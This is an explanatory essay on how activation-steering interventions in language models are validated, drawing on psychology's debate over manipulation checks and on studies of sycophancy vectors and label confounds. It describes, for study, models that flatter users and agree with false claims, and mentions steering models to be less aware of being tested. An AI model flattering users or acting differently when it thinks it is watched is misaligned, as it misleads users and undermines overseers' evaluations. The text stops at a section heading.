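# Manipulation Checks for Representation Interventions in Language Models

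## What is a representation intervention, and what has to be checked?

A representation intervention deliberately changes the numbers a language model computes as it runs, but leaves its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, unchanged. Researchers use it to make a model more honest, less inclined to flatter, or less aware that someone is testing it. Developers like the method because it alters behaviour without the expense of retraining. Scientists use it to find what causes a behaviour. For example, if strengthening an internal "honesty" signal makes a model tell the truth more often, that looks like evidence about where its truthfulness comes from.

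Both uses assume that the change altered honesty rather than something correlated with it. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they try to frighten a volunteer in a laboratory, and they call the measurement that tests this assumption a manipulation check.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, studies activations of 5,376 numbers each in Google's Gemma3-27B.

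A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the activation for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's activation on its own. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, which makes the activation at layer ℓ a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

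Here h_0 is the token's starting representation, and a_k and m_k are what the attention and the MLP of layer k add to it. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which a transformer's components exchange information. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then the scores into probabilities.

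Intervention is easy because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Anything a researcher adds at layer 15 stays in the sum that layer 16 and all later layers take as input, and nothing in the sum distinguishes it from the model's own contributions.

### Building and applying a steering vector

The commonest intervention adds a steering vector, a direction meant to strengthen or weaken a concept in the model's behaviour. The usual recipe is the difference in means. The researcher collects examples that show the concept and examples that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

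v = (mean activation on examples with the concept) − (mean activation on examples without it)

Then, while the model answers new prompts, the activation h becomes

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α should strengthen the concept and a negative α should weaken it. Suppose an activation held only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) on the examples with the concept and (1, 1) on those without. Then v would be (2, 0), and steering at α = 2 would add 4 to the first number and leave the second alone.

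*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists five standard ways of turning activations into a direction. The difference in means is one of the simplest because it requires no training. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark on which this method steered models better than more elaborate ones did.

The weakness of this recipe is that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. If the honest examples also happen to be shorter, v will partly represent brevity. Researchers try to control for the obvious unintended differences. In the multiple-choice version of the recipe, the answer that shows the trait is option A about half the time and option B the other half, so the effect of the letter should cancel. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues,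 2024) tested this version on 40 datasets and found that some vectors still steered more easily towards one letter than the other.

Other unintended differences between the contrasted prompts are harder to notice. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors by contrasting a request for, say, Kantian reasoning with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons. The two requests differ both in which ethical framework the model should apply and in whether it should apply one at all, so the vector contains both differences but is labeled only for the first.

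Researchers can also remove a concept from an activation, which is called ablation. They subtract the activation's component along the concept's direction, so h becomes h − (h·u)u, where u is the direction scaled to length one. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) removes the component of an image's activations along one concept's direction, adds it back along another's, and tests whether the model now reports the second concept.

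Replacement copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a model ten English–Spanish word pairs with the translations shuffled, then overwrote the last token's activation with the one the model produces when the pairs are correct. Because the copied activation arose naturally, the difference between the two runs can also be used to judge the size of a steering vector. The steering vector that worked on this task was 26 times as long as the typical difference, and the one that worked on a second task, in another model, was 77 times as long.

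A researcher can also steer with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary. People label these directions by looking at the text that activates them, then add one to the model's activations as usual. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used this method in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and warns that strong additions risk producing random text. Because features are labelled only after they are learned, a wrong label is another possible source of error.

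### The shock experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Stanley Schachter wanted to know whether anxious people seek company. Nobody can set a person's anxiety directly, so Schachter had to provoke it. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes how a stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. The participants then rated how anxious they felt, and after that how much they wanted to wait alone or with others.

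Anxiety is the construct in this experiment, a theoretical property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from measures. The threat of shock is the manipulation. The anxiety scale is the manipulation check, which measures, separately from the outcome, whether the manipulation changed the intended construct. The wish for company is the outcome measure, the behaviour that the experiment is meant to explain. Construct validity is the degree to which a manipulation or measure captures the construct it is named for. For example, the threat would have poor construct validity if it mostly made people angry with the experimenter.

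Hauser and colleagues give a parallel case, a sad film that also leaves viewers hostile towards the experimenter for showing it. A careful check would therefore ask about hostility as well as sadness. Nor is the check a formality, since in Schachter's follow-up studies the threat did not significantly raise anxiety overall. (How much such a check can prove is disputed among psychologists, partly because a question about anxiety can itself change how anxious a person feels.)

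Steering experiments have the same structure. The vector corresponds to the threat, the target concept to anxiety, and the model's behaviour to the wish for company. But they often lack an equivalent of the anxiety scale, which would measure the target concept separately from the behaviour. In an experiment on sycophancy, for example, a drop in agreement with users then has to serve both as the result and as the proof that the vector reduced sycophancy.

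### A vector against sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a model answers 6 when asked neutrally for 18 − 12, but answers 5 when the user believes the answer is 5. Suppose a team builds a vector from disagreeing and agreeing answers and adds it, and the model then agrees with its users far less. Has the model become less sycophantic?

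A model steered against sycophancy may just be saying "no" more often. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a steering vector against sycophancy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on pairs of opposite statements, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". On topics where the unsteered model endorsed both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% from a similar starting level. So the vector reduced agreement in general, but it reduced sycophantic agreement much more. A test that used only the false opposites of the factual statements would have missed the general effect, because the model almost never agreed with them even without steering. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that a model steered against sycophancy responded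 to an elementary mathematical truth by saying it lacked "the ability to disagree or disagree".

The vector may also favour a particular option letter. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) extracted a sycophancy vector from the small open model SmolLM3-3B and tested it on 300 held-out two-option questions. Subtracting the vector cut the average probability of the sycophantic option from 0.83 to 0.57, as expected. But adding it, which should have raised the probability, also cut it, to 0.65.

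This happened because the vector pushed the model towards one letter. Adding it multiplied the odds of A over B more than thirtyfold on average, whichever option matched the user's views, and subtracting it did the reverse. The sycophantic answer was A in half the questions and B in the other half, and the model already chose it most of the time, so a strong push towards either letter lost more sycophantic answers in one half than it could gain in the other. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the options, the push changed direction and shrank by more than half. That suggests the vector favoured both the letter A and the word "Agree", which was option A in two thirds of the questions.

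Steering might also lower a sycophancy score by making the model's answers shorter or by making it less confident. Shorter answers have less room for praise and reassurance, so a judge may well score them as less sycophantic. A model that is less sure of everything will endorse fewer claims, right or wrong. Neither effect has been shown to cause a steering result, and in Buchan's experiment the answers did not get systematically shorter at moderate strengths. Hedging has been observed, however. In a small test on 45 items, *Beacon* (2025) found that steering reduced the number of sycophantic errors, while the share of the remaining errors that were hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%.

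An intervention can also damage the model's ability to answer. At α = 4, fewer than 68% of the answers in Buchan's test were still valid. Damage like this can lower measured agreement, because a model that cannot produce a usable sentence cannot express agreement.

The effect could also come from changing a related trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with persona vectors that were not built for that purpose, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that personas of doubt and scrutiny can recover 68–98% of a purpose-built vector's effect. A model that had only become more stubborn would also pass many tests. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model ought to change its answer when the user brings real evidence, and a test that only rewards standing firm cannot distinguish a model that resists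 pressure from one that ignores evidence.

A specific vector is still possible. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B, and steering along one left the other two behaviors nearly unchanged. Their result probably differs from Buchan's largely because they contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement. Depth may matter too. Buchan steered at layer 8, and in the early layers of Qwen3-30B the two agreement directions almost coincide, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity is about 0.07. The models differ, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

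### Four claims in one sentence

Take a typical report: "We suppressed sycophancy, and the model corrected its users more often." It contains four claims.

1. The researchers delivered the intervention: the activations changed at the intended layer and tokens, by the intended amount.
2. The target concept moved: the model became less deferential to its users' opinions.
3. Nothing else relevant moved: no other change could account for the extra corrections.
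4. The movement of the concept caused the outcome: the model corrected users more often because it deferred to them less.

Delivery is the easiest to confirm, since a researcher can read the activations back, but the details matter more than reports tend to suggest. When Yang and colleagues applied their vector only to the assistant's turn, and not to the prompt, the push towards a letter almost vanished, as did most of the effect on the sycophancy score. A report that gives only the layer, such as "We steered at layer 15", is therefore an incomplete description of the intervention.

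Researchers disagree about whether interventions move the concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering changes a language model's prior belief in a hidden concept, such as a personality it could adopt. The paper's mathematical model predicted answers to persona questions with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Simple yes-saying cannot explain this result, because "Yes" fitted the persona in only half the questions. However, the mathematical model only predicts how answers shift with steering strength, and the concept's name still comes from the dataset's label.

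Xu and Sun show how misleading a vector's label can be. In three models, a written instruction to reason as a Kantian raised the score for Kantian reasoning and lowered the score for utilitarian reasoning, and an instruction to reason as a utilitarian had the reverse effect. But the vectors for each framework moved both scores the same way.

The word "relevant" in the third claim matters because almost no intervention changes only one thing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested. The conclusion about sycophancy still holds if the vector also makes the model use more commas, but not if it also makes the model contradict people at random.

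An intervention can change both a concept and an outcome without the change in the concept causing the change in the outcome. For example, a threat of shock might make people anxious and separately make them want witnesses. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because one vector can act on several features at once.

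Some settings allow stronger evidence. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves, then edited the internal representation of the current state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after comparable edits in random directions. This test works because the rules of the task determine what must follow from each state. Sycophancy has no such rules, so nobody can say in advance exactly what a slightly less deferential model must answer.

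## What can a manipulation check prove, according to psychology?

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much a manipulation check can prove. In 1953, Leon Festinger, an early authority on laboratory experiments, called it "a worthwhile precaution to check on the success of the experimental manipulations," in a passage that Hauser and colleagues quote. He worried that a manipulation might have no effect, or an effect that didn't match the concept the experimenter had in mind. A check is fairly good at detecting the first problem, but it is much less clear whether it can detect the second.

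In the follow-up studies, the threat of shock did not significantly raise anxiety. Schachter then regrouped the participants by their anxiety ratings, comparing the "truly anxious subjects" with the calmer ones regardless of which threat they had heard. The link between anxiety and the wish for company had not been significant for the original groups, but it was significant after the regrouping.

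But this comparison is no longer an experiment. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average in everything except the threat, and sorting people by their own ratings undoes that. Someone who hates being alone might report more anxiety in a strange laboratory and also want company there, without the anxiety causing the wish. The same weakness affects mediation analysis, which treats the check as a step between manipulation and outcome. In simulations, Han and Lee (2024, *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*) also found that mediation estimates become unstable when the manipulation works well and the check is precise.

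### What psychologists check in practice

Some so-called manipulation checks don't measure the construct. An instructional manipulation check, for example, tests whether participants are reading. They might see a question about which sports they play, with an instruction buried in the text to ignore the options and click somewhere else. Hauser and colleagues report that in the study that introduced this check, over 30% of participants failed it, and the experimental treatment affected only those who passed. *No Harm in Checking* (2018) recommends factual questions about the content of the experiment instead.

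Either kind of question can show that the material reached the participant, but not that it had the intended effect, since a person can remember every word of a threat without being frightened by it. The corresponding check in a language model is confirming that a steering vector reached the intended layer.

Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical articles that five journals published in 2015 and early 2016, and found at least one manipulation check in 204 of them. The share ranged from 15% in *Psychological Science* to 63% in one section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. In 180 of the 204 articles, the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure, so nobody could tell whether its position affected the results.

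Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Roughly two fifths rested on face validity alone, meaning the researchers offered no evidence except that the manipulation looked right. Most researchers had invented their manipulation for the study at hand, and most of the checks were a single self-report question. Chester said of these manipulations in *An untested foundation?* (VCU News) that "their validity is just unknown", so they may still be good.

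Checks for unintended changes are even rarer. In *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021) coded 175 studies from 2018, again from the journal section where Hauser and colleagues had found the most checks. About 40% of the studies included a check of some kind, but only 5% included one that was also meant to show that the manipulation had not affected rival causes.

Published studies also seldom report a failed check. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgment, included 58 effect sizes from studies with a manipulation check, and those studies reported a successful check for 56 of them. Either these manipulations nearly always work or failed checks tend to go unpublished. Effect sizes did not differ significantly between studies with successful checks and the rest, but because so few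 checks failed, the rest were mostly studies with no check.

### Why a passed check leaves rivals standing

In 1998 the psychologists Harold Sigall and Judson Mills argued that manipulation checks are not necessary for construct validity. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) restate the argument in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*. According to this argument, if a manipulation changed the outcome, what a check could add depends on whether anyone can think of another explanation for the result.

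| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival explanation** | The check adds nothing, because only one explanation was available anyway. | The result still stands and still has only one explanation, so the fault may lie in the check. |
| **A rival explanation exists** | The manipulation may have moved both the intended construct and the rival, so the rival survives. | The check may have been too insensitive, and it did not measure the rival, so neither explanation wins. |

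The lower left cell matters most because manipulations usually have several effects and published checks usually pass. Suppose the threat of shock makes people both anxious and angry, but only the anger makes them want company. Anxiety ratings rise, so the check passes, and the wish for company rises too. It would still be wrong to conclude that anxiety makes people seek company.

Fiedler and colleagues, who defend checks, analyse such inferences with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Applied to a check, it gives

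odds after the check = odds before × P(check result | anxiety explanation) / P(check result | anger explanation)

Schachter's case can be illustrated with invented numbers. A threat of shock frightens people whichever emotion makes them seek company, so the chance of passing the anxiety check might be 0.95 under the anxiety explanation and 0.90 under the anger explanation. The ratio is about 1.06, so a researcher who thought the two explanations equally likely would move from 50% to 51% in favour of anxiety.

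Now suppose the researcher also measures anger and finds no change. If anxiety is the cause, the chance of this result might be 0.50, since the threat could easily have annoyed people as well. If anger is the cause, the chance might be 0.05, because the scale would have to miss a real change. The ratio is 10, so the researcher's confidence that anxiety is the cause rises from 50% to 91%, far more than it would from measuring anxiety alone.

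The same arithmetic shows that passing a check can be evidence against some rival explanations, so the case against checks goes too far. If the threat frightened nobody and worked entirely through anger, a passed anxiety check would be unlikely, so a pass counts heavily against that explanation. Sigall and Mills correctly concluded that checks give no *definitive* information about rival explanations, but evidence can be useful without being definitive. Fayant and colleagues go further and call checks uninformative about construct validity. That is true for rivals that would have changed the check's result anyway, but not for the possibility that the construct never changed, unless the check responds to the wrong thing. An angry participant might, for instance, give high ratings to every unpleasant feeling on an anxiety scale.

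Sigall and Mills did see a use for checks when an experiment finds no effect. If the threat doesn't change people's wish for company, a passed check suggests that they were anxious and that the hypothesis was wrong. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, since the check may have measured something that merely accompanies anxiety.

A dispute over ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, shows why null results need this kind of evidence. A replication across many laboratories found no effect, and critics objected that the manipulation had been only partly effective. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* reanalyses the data with instrumental variables, a method that estimates the effect of the state rather than that of the manipulation. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the manipulation's effect on the outcome by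 its effect on the state. If a tiring task depletes half of the people who do it and lowers the average score by 2 points, depletion itself lowers scores by 4 points. The reanalysis also supported the null result.

The division is valid only if the task affects scores through depletion alone. If the task also bores people, and boredom accounts for 1 of the 2 points, the true effect of depletion is 2 points, but the formula still gives 4. A check can correct for a weak manipulation this way, but not for one that also affects scores in other ways.

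Sigall and Mills do not seem to have persuaded their colleagues. Fayant and colleagues surveyed 101 researchers at a 2016 conference in Geneva and asked them to review a short summary of an experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Half of the summaries mentioned a successful check on likeability. About 78% of the researchers said that a well-designed social psychology experiment needs a manipulation check, compared with 60% in Sigall and Mills's survey.

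Fayant and colleagues also argue that checks do harm by making researchers too confident, but their evidence for this is weak. Researchers who read about a successful check rated their certainty in the causal claim at 5.12 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.53 for the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and its confidence interval ran from slightly negative to fairly large.

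The result was clearer for a different question, whether a check allows the conclusion that likeability caused the persuasion. Among researchers whose summary had no check, 71% said that adding one would allow this conclusion, but only 40% of those whose summary had a check said that it did. The researchers thus expected more from a missing check than they found in an actual one, which suggests that they demand checks partly out of habit. Trafimow, in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, likewise argues that researchers overestimate how much checks help rule out alternative hypotheses.

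### When the check changes the result

Answering a question about anxiety can change what a participant feels or does next. This is known as reactivity, so a check may not be the neutral measurement assumed so far. Hauser and colleagues collect examples in which a check cancelled an effect, created one or altered the state it was supposed to measure.

In one experiment, making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first asked them how they felt. Describing the sorrow probably led people to connect it with what had just happened in the laboratory, so they no longer took it as a sign of how their lives were going. A researcher who always included the question would have concluded that sorrow has no effect on life satisfaction.

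The opposite happened in research on ease of recall, which studies how people's judgments depend on how easily examples come to mind. Across several versions of the experiment, ease of recall affected judgments only when participants had first rated how difficult the recall was. The effect may therefore have come from combining a difficult task with a question that made people notice the difficulty.

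Other checks changed the body's response. People who had to rate their anger had a different cardiovascular reaction to provocation from people who did not, and naming the emotion in a photograph of a face reduced activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. A questionnaire about hostility might let people vent their anger, or it might turn a vague irritation into a definite grudge. Since the effect can go either way, researchers can't simply subtract a standard correction. (A check may also reveal the hypothesis and so produce a demand effect, but none of these examples requires the participant to have guessed anything.)

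It is unclear how common reactivity is. Hauser and Schwarz (2015) found that people who had just passed an instructional check spent longer on later reasoning problems and answered them more reflectively. But in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) found no evidence in two studies with 816 people that attention checks affected the validity of a well-established management questionnaire. The two findings are compatible, because a more careful frame of mind should matter more for trick questions than for questions about one's manager.

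Moving the check to the end keeps it from affecting the outcome measure, but the outcome measure can then affect the check. Someone who has just punished an offensive stranger may no longer feel angry, so a successful manipulation looks like a failure. Or the person may infer from the punishment that they must have been angry, and report anger they never felt.

Psychologists had a long public argument about manipulation checks over a study in which people held a pen in their mouths. In the original experiment, published in 1988, participants who held the pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, rated cartoons as funnier than those who held it between their lips. A replication in many laboratories, published in 2016, found no such effect. But the replicators had added a manipulation check and pointed a video camera at the participants to verify that they held the pen correctly.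 Fritz Strack, who led the original study, suggested that the camera made people self-conscious and so interfered with the effect.

Noah, Schul and Mayo then ran the experiment with and without a camera. The effect appeared only without the camera, but the difference between the two effects was not itself significant by the usual standard, so the data did not establish that the camera was responsible. Psychologists still disagree about whether the camera suppressed a real effect or the effect does not exist.

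The general way to settle such questions is the Solomon four-group design, which Campbell and Stanley recommended in 1963 for experiments that test people before and after a treatment. Applied to manipulation checks, it has one group with the manipulation and the check, one with only the manipulation, one with only the check, and one with neither. The influence of the check on the treatment effect is then

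(treated − untreated, with the check) − (treated − untreated, without the check)

Suppose the average wish for company among people who fill in the anxiety scale is 7 with the threat and 4 without it. Among people who don't fill it in, the average is 5 with the threat and 4 without it. The threat has an effect of 3 points with the check and 1 point without it, so the check has tripled the apparent effect.

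Hauser and colleagues say that researchers hardly ever use this design. One reason is probably the number of participants it requires. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of this difference is twice that of the average treatment effect, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many participants. The larger standard error also helps explain how the camera experiment could end without a clear answer.

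Hauser and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by using measures that participants don't notice, such as frowning, distance from another person, or how often someone writes "we" rather than "I", or by testing the manipulation beforehand on different people. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a study of gender stereotypes in health messages, reports that the researchers moved their checks into five separate pilot tests because early trials with the checks inside the main questionnaire tired the participants. Researchers who rely on a pilot test have to assume that participants in the main experiment will react as the pilot group did. Hauser and colleagues warn that this assumption weakens with time, as materials become dated and words change their meaning.

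### Better checks, or something else?

Fiedler and colleagues instead conclude from bad checks that psychologists should design better ones. Their main argument is that a hypothesis of the form "a change in x causes a change in y" predicts a change in y only if x changed. Without a check, a failed replication might mean that the hypothesis is false or that the manipulation didn't change x this time.

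They rank attention checks lowest, along with questions so blatant that they reveal the desired answer. A check that actually measures the intended construct ranks higher. The highest rank goes to what they call a diagnostic check, which also rules out changes in rival constructs. Adding the anger scale to the anxiety scale makes a check diagnostic, and the example with Bayes' theorem shows why this provides much stronger evidence.

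Finding the right rival construct can be hard, especially when the intended construct is a special case of a broader one. In some experiments, thinking about death made people more politically conservative. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a general sense of incompleteness, since reminding students that they have not yet graduated, or interrupting them in the middle of a task, may produce a similar shift. The original experiments would pass both a check on thoughts of death and a check that anger and sadness had stayed the same, even if incompleteness caused the shift.

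As for reactivity, Fiedler and colleagues reply that a clever researcher can always find an unobtrusive check. In one study, researchers in their laboratory tried to make people focus on either achieving gains or preventing losses, and checked the manipulation by recording which kind of words people spotted in a crossword puzzle. A researcher can also measure several things that theory links to the construct. For example, a good mood should make people faster, more creative, and more prone to stereotyping and false memories, so a manipulation that produces all these effects has probably improved their mood.

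They say that researchers should always include a check, but later accept that an experiment doesn't need one if a pilot study or earlier work has validated the manipulation. They also admit that no check can rule out every side effect, and ask only that researchers rule out the rival explanations that matter to the theory.

Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, rejects checks much more firmly, calling them "at best uninformative" and more likely to weaken the test of a causal hypothesis. Gruijters proposes four things to do instead, which are easiest to see in Schachter's case:

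- **Assess how specific the manipulation is.** Does the threat of shock change anxiety alone, or anger and curiosity too?
- **Evaluate theoretical risk.** A theory earns more support from a prediction that would probably fail if the theory were false, such as that frightened people will want the company only of others who face the same shock.
- **Try to cast doubt on alternatives.** If anger at the experimenter is a plausible cause, a recorded announcement could deliver the threat and leave nobody to be angry with.
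- **Compare the explanations.** The researcher asks which one accounts best for all the results together, including the awkward ones.

*Distinguishing Constructs from Variables in Designing Research* (Calder, Brendl and colleagues, 2020) argues similarly that researchers should infer the best explanation and stop trying to match each construct to one variable.

These proposals are closer to Fiedler's than the rhetoric suggests. Testing how specific a manipulation is usually requires measuring what else it changes, which is most of what a diagnostic check does. Fayant and colleagues also call for convergent and discriminant evidence (classically presented in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix), several different manipulations of the same construct, and pilot tests. Nobody in this debate defends the most common practice, which is to ask a single question about the target construct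 and nothing else. The disagreement is about whether such a question is a modest first step or a distraction that makes researchers stop looking further.

### The case of lost control

A popular manipulation from research on personal control shows how much a routine check can miss. Psychologists tested whether people who feel they lack control compensate by seeing order elsewhere, for example in conspiracy theories, superstition or a controlling God. To create the feeling, they asked participants to remember an event they had no control over, while a comparison group remembered an event they did control. Several early studies found the predicted effects, but a number of later attempts did not.

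Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, examined what these reminders do, beginning with the memories people described. In one set of 627 descriptions by students, a third of the people who wrote about lacking control described active attempts to influence events, and about a fifth told a story that ended well. These people may have been remembering how they regained control. The memories of lacking control were also more negative, more emotional and more often about failure than memories of having control.

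They then compared three versions of the manipulation in an experiment with 506 people. One version asked people to recall any event, one an unpleasant event and one a pleasant event. The table shows how people who remembered lacking control differed from those who remembered having it.

| Event requested | Less control over the remembered event (the usual check) | Less control over life now | More negative feelings now | More fatigue from the task |
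|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpleasant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but high in both groups |
| Pleasant | Yes | No | No | No |

All three versions passed the usual check, in which people report how much control they had during the event. Passing only confirms that they followed the instructions and remembered the right kind of event, not that they feel less in control now, which is what the theory is about. When Bukowski and colleagues asked people how in control they felt now, the pleasant version had no significant effect.

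The other two versions did lower people's present sense of control, but they also made people feel worse. So if people become more inclined to believe in conspiracies after writing about a helpless moment, the cause could be the lack of control or the bad mood. The pleasant version removes the difference in mood, but it apparently removes the effect on control too.

In the version with unpleasant events, participants in the low-control group described the event and then had to give three reasons why the future is uncontrollable. This nearly gave them the answer to a later question about control over their lives. Many people in the high-control group dropped out, perhaps because few could think of an unpleasant event they had fully controlled, so the two groups may have ended up with different kinds of people.

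There are some reasons for caution. The measure of present control covered life in general, and a reminder might change a passing feeling of control without changing a settled belief about it. The pleasant version may also affect a related construct, the sense that the world is random. Impure manipulations probably don't explain all the failed replications, because Bukowski and colleagues list one that used both the original manipulation and the original outcome measure.

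Even so, this is the situation Sigall and Mills described. The check passed every time, whether the manipulation changed both the intended construct and a rival or had no detectable effect on the intended one. Bukowski and colleagues could tell these cases apart only because they also measured mood, fatigue and current sense of control.

### Which objections depend on the subject?

The inferential objection follows from the fact that one manipulation can change several things, any of which might cause the outcome. This is true of fertiliser trials and steering vectors as well as threats of shock, so the objection doesn't depend on human psychology. Hiding the check from the subject doesn't answer it. Neither does a Solomon design, which can show that asking about anxiety didn't affect the outcome, but not that anxiety caused it.

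Reactivity occurs only if the subject registers the check and this affects the outcome. Hauser and colleagues attribute the problem to participants being human beings rather than solutions in a dish. Running the check with a hidden camera or on a separate pilot group can eliminate reactivity without ruling out any rival explanation.

If a researcher asks a steered model how honest it is being and then gives it the main task in the same conversation, the check can affect how the model does the task, because the question and answer are now part of its input. Unlike a psychologist, who cannot run the same volunteer twice from the same starting state, the researcher can avoid this by asking the question in a separate run with the same vector and prompt.

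## Did steering move the concept or only the answer?

Running the check separately from the main task prevents reactivity but doesn't rule out other explanations. The simplest is that steering changed only the answer. Many steering experiments score a model by the word or option letter it produces, and a vector can make one word or letter more likely without changing how the model judges the question. Yang and colleagues found this when their sycophancy vector favoured the letter A. Three studies from 2026 tried different ways to separate effects on the concept from effects on the answer.

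### How a label gets into the vector

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for spotting contradictions. In every successful example the model is about to write "contradiction", and in every failed one it is about to write "entailment" (the term for a statement that follows from another). As a rough approximation, the activation at that point is a sum:

h = (what the model has worked out) + (the word it is about to write) + (everything else)

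With enough examples, "everything else" averages out, and the difference in means becomes

v = (difference in what the model has worked out) + (difference between the two words)

More data will not separate the two remaining parts, because they always occur together. The second part could even make up the whole vector. Researchers usually address this by balancing the words across the two sets of examples, as they do with option letters.

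In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a model that answered "entailment" to nearly everything, so steering could correct its errors on contradictions just by making it write "contradiction" more often. They point out that this confound arises in any two-answer task where a model's failures fall mostly on one answer. Researchers are also most likely to want to repair a model on those tasks.

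### From a vector to a word

The model computes its logits by multiplying the final activation h by an output matrix W, which has one column for each word in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, adding a steering vector at this point gives

(h + αv)W = hW + αvW

The extra term αvW doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. Steering adds α v·(w_C − w_E) to the log odds of "contradiction" over "entailment", where w_C and w_E are the columns of W for those two words, whether or not the statements contradict each other.

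If v·(w_C − w_E) is 2 and α is 1.5, the log odds rise by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A model that gave "contradiction" a 10% chance would now give it 69%. On a test made up of contradictions, this would look like a large improvement in reasoning.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same effect in a simplified model of a language model. In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M(z) is larger when the examples with the concept favour z more strongly than the examples without it do, so a label that ends every example with the concept gets a large boost.

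Real models complicate the algebra in two ways. First, they rescale the activation before multiplying it by W, so the shift is only approximately constant. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, still found that the logit a vector alone gives the target word predicts how much steering raises that word's probability, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. Second, a vector added before the last layer passes through the remaining layers, which can transform it.

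In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector produced about 75% of the vector's accuracy gain. The vector did improve accuracy, but the label "reasoning vector" would misdescribe most of what it did. Vectors at earlier layers changed the final activation in a quite different direction.

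The choice of layer can make the confound worse. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of question with one-word answers, such as arithmetic and capital cities. At layer 15 of 26, a small trained network could recover the answer from the activation in most cases, but steering had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where applying the output matrix directly to the activation can produce the right word. A researcher who tries every layer and keeps the one with the largest effect on one-word answers will therefore tend to pick a layer where the vector acts almost directly on words.

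In the mathematical model of Bigelow and colleagues, steering towards a genuine concept adds a constant to its log odds, whatever the input. A constant shift therefore does not by itself show that a vector carries only a label. A vector for the concept of contradiction and one that only favours the word "contradiction" could produce identical results on the original test. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change which word expresses the concept.

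### Reassigning the letters

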